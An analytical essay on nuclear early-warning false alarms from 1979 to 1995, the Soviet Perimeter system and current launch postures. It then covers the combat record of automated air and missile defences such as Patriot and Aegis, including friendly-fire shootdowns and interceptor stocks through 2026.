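On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack, meant for testing, had reached the live display. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the event to Carter in a secret memorandum, and Odom (1979) passed it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*.

NORAD was running test software on the same computers that handled real warnings, and the simulated attack crossed over to the live display. Nobody could reproduce how this happened. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

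The cross-check between sensors worked well. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were operating normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no missiles either. In less than six minutes the threat assessment conference had judged the warning false. By then ten fighters and the president's flying command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

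How close this came to a launch depends partly on whether nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown had the best information and was unlikely to lie in a secret memorandum to the president. But he also suggested ways to reassure Congress and the press, so he was hardly neutral.

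The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders. The American reply called his message inaccurate and unacceptable, and was unpersuasive as assurance. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought its tone insulting and privately admitted that false alerts were not rare.

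### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's duty officer called NORAD, which had detected no missiles. The officer still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screens also began to show missiles, and at one point they showed 220 as having already landed.

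NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment that prepared the message began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending.

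The officers suspected an error almost at once, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown at different command posts did not match. It still took 32 minutes to close the conference, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

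Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred. A software patch installed after the first alarm failed to stop the false message, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests. Fixing the chip, the testing procedures and the facilities cost more than $16 million, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

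The two bodies that examined the alarms for Congress drew different conclusions. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to "unleashing nuclear war", since people had caught the machine's error before anyone did anything irrevocable. The GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They could both be right, because nobody was about to launch a missile, but many aircraft were preparing to take off in response to a random number. The defence website Warrior Maven relies on the senators when it says that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated.

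Historians also disagree about the date of one false alarm. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, was about to ring Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates and the National Security Archive place the calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which suggests 1979. But the hour fits June 1980, and so does the figure of 2,200, which is the sort of number a faulty chip would produce by inserting twos among zeros.

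Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also wanted to fix them "with a minimum of publicity", partly because of how the Soviets might see them. Repeated false alarms are frightening, and if operators learn to ignore them, an adversary has more reason to attack.

### The Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American land-based missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

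The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, and that night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. By his own account, he decided within about five minutes and thought his chance of being right was no better than even. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, found none.

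Petrov's job was to pass on the warning with his assessment of it. He had no button to press, although popular accounts say he saved the world by refusing to press one. Had he reported the warning as real, the General Staff would have had a few minutes to check it against the radars, and the leadership would then have had to decide how to respond. It is unknown whether they would have waited for the radars. It is fair to say that Petrov removed a serious danger at an early stage, but it is much less clear how many more safeguards would have held without him.

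### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

Unlike the other false alarms, the one on 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket, which scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large object climbing fast from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. It resembled a submarine-launched missile, and Russian planners feared that a single high-altitude explosion might blind their radars before a larger attack.

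Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up the chain of command until it activated the briefcase that lets the Russian president authorise a nuclear strike. By the usual account, officers could see after about eight minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

This is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while it was going on, so many writers rank it as the most dangerous. Others are sceptical. Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but his war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reasons to want to look commanding. There was also no political crisis at the time, and a war would be unlikely to begin with a single rocket.

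### When to believe an alarm

The officers in these cases were combining what the machine reported with how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Probability theory gives an exact rule for doing so. Let A be the chance of an attack on a given day, D the chance that the system detects a real attack, and F the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm means an attack is

DA / (DA + F(1 − A))

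A hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, a million days would contain 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would be correct only about 9% of the time. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, 10,000 days would contain the same 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms but only about ten false ones, so an alarm would be correct about 91% of the time.

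The equipment and its false alarm rate are the same in both cases. Leaders have good reason to doubt any alarm in quiet times, so a false one does little harm. During a crisis they have good reason to believe an alarm, even though one in eleven is still false.

The real figures are probably worse. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, none of them about an actual attack, which is one every 137 days or so. Using that as the false alarm rate gives:

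| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm one day in 1,000 | False alarm one day in 137 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 58% |

A crisis can also raise the false alarm rate, because armed forces move about, hold exercises and test missiles, and because a third party has more reason to fake an attack. The 1 in 100 chance of an attack is only an estimate. If frightened leaders believe it when the true chance is still 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 9%.

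Checking a second kind of sensor makes it much easier to tell a real attack from a false alarm. If a radar with the same error rates, and errors independent of the satellite's, also indicates an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises in quiet times from 9% to about 99%. If the radar is working and detects nothing, the probability in a crisis falls from 91% to about 9%. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 roughly fit this second case, because the faults lay in the computers and communications, and officers could still check the sensors directly.

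Waiting for radar confirmation, however, can use up nearly half of the warning time, since Wainstein and colleagues give about 27 minutes of warning for satellites and 15 for the northern radars. The main drawback of launch on warning is that it makes the most useful check the hardest to find time for. The Department of Defense argued in June 1980 that short flight times made a semi-automated warning system necessary, and nobody has solved this problem.

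Machine learning could process the data faster, but it may also remove the human check. Falcone and colleagues imagine an American sergeant in 2028 whose new software reports an attack without letting him see the raw data, so he cannot check the warning as the officers did in 1980. Software trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might also misread a new North Korean one. A long record of correct results would not prove much, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since 1945. Such a record also encourages automation bias.

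### What near misses can show

The fact that none of the alarms led to war does not prove that they were harmless. If one had, there might be few archives and few historians, so the surviving records all come from a world in which the safeguards or luck held. Survivors would find that no alarm had led to war whether the chance of disaster at each one had been one in a million or one in three.

Even without this problem, the numbers are too small to give a precise estimate of the chance of launch. Five alarms with no launch are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of launch as high as 45% each time. If the 147 conferences on possible threats are the right thing to count, the upper limit falls to about 2%. Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* of seven false alarms since 1960, but NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications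 errors alone might produce two or three a year. The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Soviet records are much less complete than American ones.

The early stages of an alarm give better evidence, because people survive them whatever happens. About one in 37 American conferences on possible threats led to a threat assessment. The fraction of threat assessments that would reach the president may not be the same, but an increase in the number that do would be a useful warning sign. In most of the cases, the safeguard that worked was a comparison with another sensor or with later tracking data. Only Petrov had to rely mainly on his own judgement.

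People who agree about these facts interpret them differently. Brown concluded from the November alarm that the system corrects its errors before they spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the standard study, treats the same events as what the sociologist Charles Perrow had called normal accidents, which happen because complicated systems allow small faults to combine in ways nobody planned for. He thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual to avoid admitting that they had designed the system badly. His best argument is that separate events could have coincided. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 and the chip failure came eleven weeks apart, and if they had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the screens showed 200 more. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became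 a leading critic of high alert levels, added that launch under attack weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was happening or had already happened.

### How Perimeter worked

Guaranteed retaliation reduces the need to launch on warning, and the Soviet Union tried to guarantee it with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Much of what the public knows about the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises his interview with Wired. Yarynich dated the system to 1985.

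In the usual account, Perimeter lay dormant until a senior official switched it on during a crisis. It then monitored a network of sensors for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked its communication links to the General Staff. A working link meant that somebody was still alive to give orders, and the system did nothing more. A dead link was treated as a sign that nobody was left to give them, according to The National Interest's *Dead Hand*. Authority to launch then passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. The crew could fire command rockets from hardened silos. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they flew across the country they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

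Accounts of Perimeter disagree mainly about the crew. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic, with a few officers in the bunker making the final move. Gizmodo mentions only one person, but it also quotes Blair's 1993 New York Times article, which revealed the system to the public. That article referred to communications rockets "launched automatically by radio command". Some accounts also leave a decision to the people in the missile silos who receive the order. Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people with so much automation around them.

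The crew may matter less than the argument suggests. By the time the officers had authority to launch, their instruments would show nuclear explosions and a dead line to Moscow. They could refuse, but with nobody to ask and no independent way to check the readings, they would have little information beyond what was already available to the system.

Perimeter was in one way safer than launch on warning. It waited for nuclear explosions, so radar echoes from the moon or a faulty chip in a message circuit could not have set it off. Someone also had to switch it on first. But these conditions are less independent than they seem. The system would be on only in a crisis, and a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, might both trigger the sensors and cut the line to the General Staff.

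It is uncertain whether Perimeter still runs. The National Security Archive judged in 2012 that only Russian declassification could show how the system had developed. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, had told a newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Such remarks are easy to make, and the threat they convey works about equally well if the system no longer runs.

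### Warning postures today

Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists reliable data about a ballistic missile attack as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons, which allows for launch on warning. China is moving in the same direction. For decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing a strike. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, describes progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which a warning would allow China to fire before the first enemy warhead explodes. According to the report, China has probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into its new silo fields, and its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Chinese planners could defend this posture with the same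 arguments American planners used in the 1970s. But a third large arsenal may come to depend on its operators' ability to recognise a false alarm, and Chinese operators have had much less practice at this than their American and Russian counterparts.

North Korea went further on paper with a law of September 2022, which says that if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. Nobody outside the country knows whether this involves a machine. It may only mean that officers already have their orders, which would be predelegation. The law fits the expectation of Horowitz and colleagues that states worried about their ability to retaliate will find risky arrangements attractive. It also creates a problem for the United States and South Korea in a conventional war, because North Korea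 might mistake a strike on an ordinary headquarters or radio mast for an attack on its nuclear command.

The main American proposal for slowing the decision to launch is "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld suggested and Falcone and colleagues develop. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike by some or all of the nuclear forces. He would cancel it if the warning proved false, but the forces could still carry it out if he died or lost contact. He would no longer have to choose within minutes between inaction and an irreversible act, and an enemy would gain less from trying to confuse him.

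The risk from a false alarm depends on what the forces do if no further message arrives. If they need proof of an actual explosion before they fire, a false alarm cannot start a war by itself, but any silos destroyed in the meantime will be unusable, so retaliation would depend mostly on submarines. If the order stands unless the president cancels it, the forces fire by default, as they would under an automatic system, and a lost connection could turn a false alarm into a strike. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might trick several sensors at once into reporting an attack and then jam communications, but they argue that an undamaged country would have other ways to get the cancellation through.

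## The combat record of automated air and missile defences

Air and missile defences have fired at thousands of real targets. They have stopped most of the missiles Iran has aimed at defended areas since 2024, but they have also shot down an airliner and several friendly jets. By contrast, nobody can measure how well an early-warning system would recognise a real nuclear attack, because none has ever had to do so.

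### How operators and machines share the work

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. John Hawley, a psychologist who spent more than 35 years studying how soldiers use Patriot, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

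Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a legitimate target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. After the war, the Army was very confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does.

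Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is more flexible. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains that the crew writes if-then rules, called doctrine statements, for handling a track based on features such as speed, height and heading. In three of Aegis's four modes, a person must act before a missile launches. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone intervenes. A captain can therefore automate the response to fast, low-flying missiles and keep human approval for everything else.

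Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery does not fire at those heading for empty ground, which saves interceptors. A soldier supervises, but a rocket from Gaza can reach the nearest Israeli towns in about 15 seconds, so the soldier has little time to question the prediction. In March 2018 the system misidentified machine-gun fire from Gaza as rockets and launched about 20 interceptors. The Israeli military blamed an oversensitive setting for the mistake, which cost roughly a million dollars and hurt nobody.

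### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The Vincennes fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's memories. The data showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. A sailor had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointing at the airport and picked up another aircraft. Others in the control room called out that the plane was descending, although their consoles held the correct figures. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat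 and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected.

The crew made a mistake even though the sensors worked, and the design of the displays made that mistake easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position but not whether it was climbing. To find out, an operator had to call up its altitude on a small display and compare successive readings during a gun battle.

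More automation might have saved the airliner if the ship had been allowed to fire only at diving aircraft, since the airliner was not diving. But a rule allowing the ship to fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored radio warnings would have led to the same shootdown without a human mistake.

Iran's government insisted that the Americans had shot the plane down deliberately. Some historians think this belief helped persuade it to accept a ceasefire with Iraq a few weeks later, because the attack seemed to show that the United States was entering the war. The accident may therefore have had the same effect as a threat, though nobody in Washington had made one.

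### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force inquiry found that the battery should still have picked up a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, using generic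 criteria that ignored the absence of Iraqi aircraft in the air. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The second was a US Navy F-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so that someone would check before anything was fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires if it has a valid target, and one did. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the ballistic missile's expected position, and found the F-18 instead.

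Both accidents began with a machine error. In the Tornado case, the missile crew trusted the software, as they had been trained to do. In the F-18 case, the safeguard itself caused the accident, because an order that would have been harmless in one mode caused the system to fire in the other. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

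These mistakes were very rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one in every 20,500. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Real targets were scarce, as they are for nuclear warning systems in quiet times.

The Defense Science Board blamed the IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and poor data links that left some batteries isolated. It also found that a largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and recommended running the batteries manually.

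Hawley doubts that operators can do what this requires of them. A general had described the problem to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds, and Hawley says that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice. He had warned the Army about this in 1992. Even so, he thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo, which would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. Highly automated operation therefore makes the defence credible against many missiles but is also the most dangerous mode for friendly aircraft, and a battery may have to deal with both missiles and friendly aircraft in the same hour.

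The accidents also weakened the defence. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Patriot could effectively no longer defend against them. The restriction made no difference, because Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas. If Iraq had kept some back and learned of the restriction, Patriot's excellent record would have done little to deter it from firing them.

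### USS Gettysburg

In late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a Navy count of more than 200 attempts to engage American naval forces by December 2024. On the night of 21 December, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had ejected just in time. The second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths.

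The ship had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a long chain of faults from the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF equipment was not working, and the sailors on duty did not know. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on board. The radar plane overhead also had problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

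One of the airmen then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. Even an excellent means of shutting the system off would have been little use to the second jet, which was under attack about a minute after the first.

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. He was in the loop, and the Navy relieved him of command a month later. But he relied on incorrect labels from equipment that had failed without the Gettysburg crew noticing, so both the people and the machine contributed to the mistake. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had misread correct data.

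The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more of the blame on people. It lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention the equipment. Navy officials told TWZ, however, that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The software problem was a common-mode failure that replacing captains would not have fixed.

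### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official account from the American headquarters for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. It does not say whether the fire came from the ground or the air.

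Many readers assumed that a missile battery was responsible. A day later, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ could not independently confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). The Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky added in *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) that investigators were also checking whether ground-based systems had been involved.

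If the reports are right that a pilot misidentified the jets, the incident is not evidence about automated batteries, though it may be evidence about the information that defenders share. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense*, a commentary on the war, blames coalition forces for fighting one battle with several unconnected pictures of the sky. The Defense Science Board had made the same complaint 21 years earlier. No final inquiry appears to be public, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's statement of 2 March for the three losses.

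### What the defences stopped

Governments count their own interceptions, and early counts can be badly wrong. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that congressional and independent analysts later concluded that Patriot might have missed every one. An explosion near a Scud looks like a success from the ground, even if the warhead keeps falling.

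The success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. Suppose an attacker fires 500 missiles, the defenders let 100 of them fall on empty ground, and 60 of the other 400 get through. An official could honestly give the success rate as 85% (the share stopped of those the defence tried to stop), 68% (the share stopped of all those fired) or 88% (the share of all those fired that did no damage).

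The main figures for recent attacks are:

| Attack | What the attacker fired | Reported result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | More than 300 drones and missiles | 99% intercepted | Israeli military |
| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | About 180 to 200 ballistic missiles | No official rate; about 30 hits on one air base | Outside analysts using satellite images |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | More than 500 ballistic missiles | 86% intercepted | Israeli military |
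| Iran on American forces, Israel and Arab states, February to April 2026 | No total given with the count | More than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 drones intercepted | CENTCOM |

The 99% figure for April 2024 overstates the defence's performance. Many of the weapons were slow drones that fighter jets could chase for hours, and American officials later told reporters that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles had failed on launch or crashed on the way. The October attack used only ballistic missiles, and far more of them landed.

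The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli military put its interception rate for June 2025 at 86%. If that is a share of all 500 missiles, about 70 got through, which fits the newspaper's report that dozens caused extensive damage. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* cites a rate of about 90% against an estimated 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones.

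Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, gave the 2026 totals to the Senate in *Statement for the Record* (Cooper, 2026). He reported how many weapons the American, Israeli and Arab defences had intercepted, but not how many Iran had fired, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from his figures. The US Army's missile defence commander put the Army's share at more than 1,200 missiles and drones, which TWZ calculates is about 16% of the total. CENTCOM declined to provide figures for the Navy and Air Force.

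Outside analysts broadly agree that the defence worked. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the interception rates as high but not perfect. Park adds that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American and allied operations. In March 2026 an Iranian drone attack killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba, and another attack reportedly damaged five refuelling aircraft at a Saudi air base.

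By the end of 2024, the US Navy had reported no hits on American warships in the Red Sea. One missile came within about a mile of a destroyer that January before the ship's automatic gun destroyed it. But the Houthis sank two merchant ships in 2024 and killed at least four sailors.

### Failures after detection

An automated defence can detect a missile and still fail to fire at it. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, although a Patriot radar had detected it. The GAO traced the failure to the Patriot battery's clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second, which a binary computer cannot store exactly, so each tick introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The software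 therefore looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and dropped the track.

This was a common-mode failure, and the machine alone was to blame. The corrected software reached Dhahran a day later.

It is less certain why the defenders of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, failed to stop a drone from an Iranian-backed militia that killed three soldiers there on 28 January 2024. Officials initially said that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. The Washington Post then reported an early assessment that the drone had flown too low for anyone to detect it. If the first account is right, the defenders made the opposite mistake to the Gettysburg's crew, treating an enemy as a friend. Making crews or software slower to fire reduces the danger to friendly aircraft but makes this mistake more likely, and only better identification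 can reduce both risks.

### Running out of interceptors

A defence can also fail by running out of interceptors. In June 2025 American forces fired more than 150 Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot can. TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran’s Barrages* attributes the figure to unnamed officials quoted in the Wall Street Journal, who said it was nearly a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors the Pentagon had ever bought.

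The 2026 war used far more. CSIS estimates American stocks as follows:

| Interceptor | Before the war | At the ceasefire, 8 April | 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,300 | 1,030 | 759 to 827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232 to 262 | 234 to 278 |

These are outside estimates with a wide margin of error. An earlier CSIS report, summarised by the Daily Caller News Foundation, put the number of Patriots used at between 1,060 and 1,430. The THAAD estimates are also hard to reconcile. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites the Payne Institute, a research centre in Colorado, for 198 interceptors fired in the first 16 days, whereas the CSIS figures imply 190 to 220 over all 39 days. Either the batteries fired very few in the last three weeks or one of the estimates is wrong.

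Both sets of figures suggest that replacing the THAAD interceptors would take about two years at the production rate of 96 a year, though the manufacturer plans to raise that rate to 400. Small Wars Journal calculates that the pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors would last only 75 days in another war of the same intensity. It also warns that the United States has only 13 THAAD radars, and a battery that loses its radar cannot use its interceptors. *Exquisite defense fails in practice*, published by POGO, a watchdog group critical of Pentagon spending, contrasts the loss of sensors in combat with THAAD's record of 12 hits out of 12 in tests between 2007 and 2015.

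Some of the American interceptors were used to defend Israel. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel fired fewer than 100 of its long-range Arrow 3 interceptors in the 2026 war, while American ships fired more than 100 interceptors of their own. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the two countries had shared the burden fairly if fighter aircraft and other defences were also counted. An attacker estimating how long Israel can hold out therefore has to consider how many interceptors the United States can spare.

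A shortage of interceptors can change how a defence operates even before they run out. Park expects the United States and its partners to take more risks, presumably by firing fewer interceptors at each missile or protecting fewer places. In September 2026 an Iranian strike on an air base in Jordan damaged nine American aircraft, one of them severely, according to articles cited by the Congressional Research Service. There is no public evidence that a shortage of interceptors let the missiles through.

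### Whether success deterred anyone

Iran and the Houthis kept attacking some of the best-defended targets in the world. One explanation is that they had aims that interceptors could not fully defeat, such as making a political point or using up the defender's stock of interceptors. A missile that the defence shoots down still partly serves those aims, so even a perfect interception rate may not deter attackers with such aims.

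This partly fits Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Iran was responding to an Israeli strike on its consulate compound in Damascus, and officials in neighbouring countries said Iran had warned them days ahead. But American officials believed that Iran had meant to cause serious damage, and firing more than 100 ballistic missiles would have been dangerous even if Iran had meant it only as a gesture.

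Iran's strategy in 2026 was to pressure the Gulf states so that they would urge President Trump to stop the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A few missiles or drones getting through might be enough to achieve this.

Exhaustion may have worked even if Iran did not plan it. TWZ, citing media reports, says that Trump moved from military to economic pressure on Iran largely because of concern about low stocks. If so, the side with the missile defences was the one that held back. In the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*, Cooper disputes that cheap drones are draining expensive defences, explaining that American forces now attack Iran with cheap drones of their own and make it spend more on defence. But this does not reduce the number of Patriot interceptors needed to stop a ballistic missile.

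The attackers may also have doubted the defences. Iran changed its methods as if it had learned from April 2024, leaving out the slow drones in October and landing about 30 missiles on a single air base. But by the later wars it had plenty of evidence that most of its missiles would fail, and it fired them anyway. It didn't have to overestimate its chances to do so, because under the attacker's inequality, leakage of 14% could make an attack worthwhile if the prize was large or the cost low.

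Iran also had less reason to hold back in June 2025 and February 2026, because it was already under attack when it fired and had no assurance that restraint would keep it safe. The Houthi attacks on shipping are a clearer failure of deterrence, because they started when the United States was not bombing the Houthis. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2024) that these attacks were continuing after more than a year of American operations.

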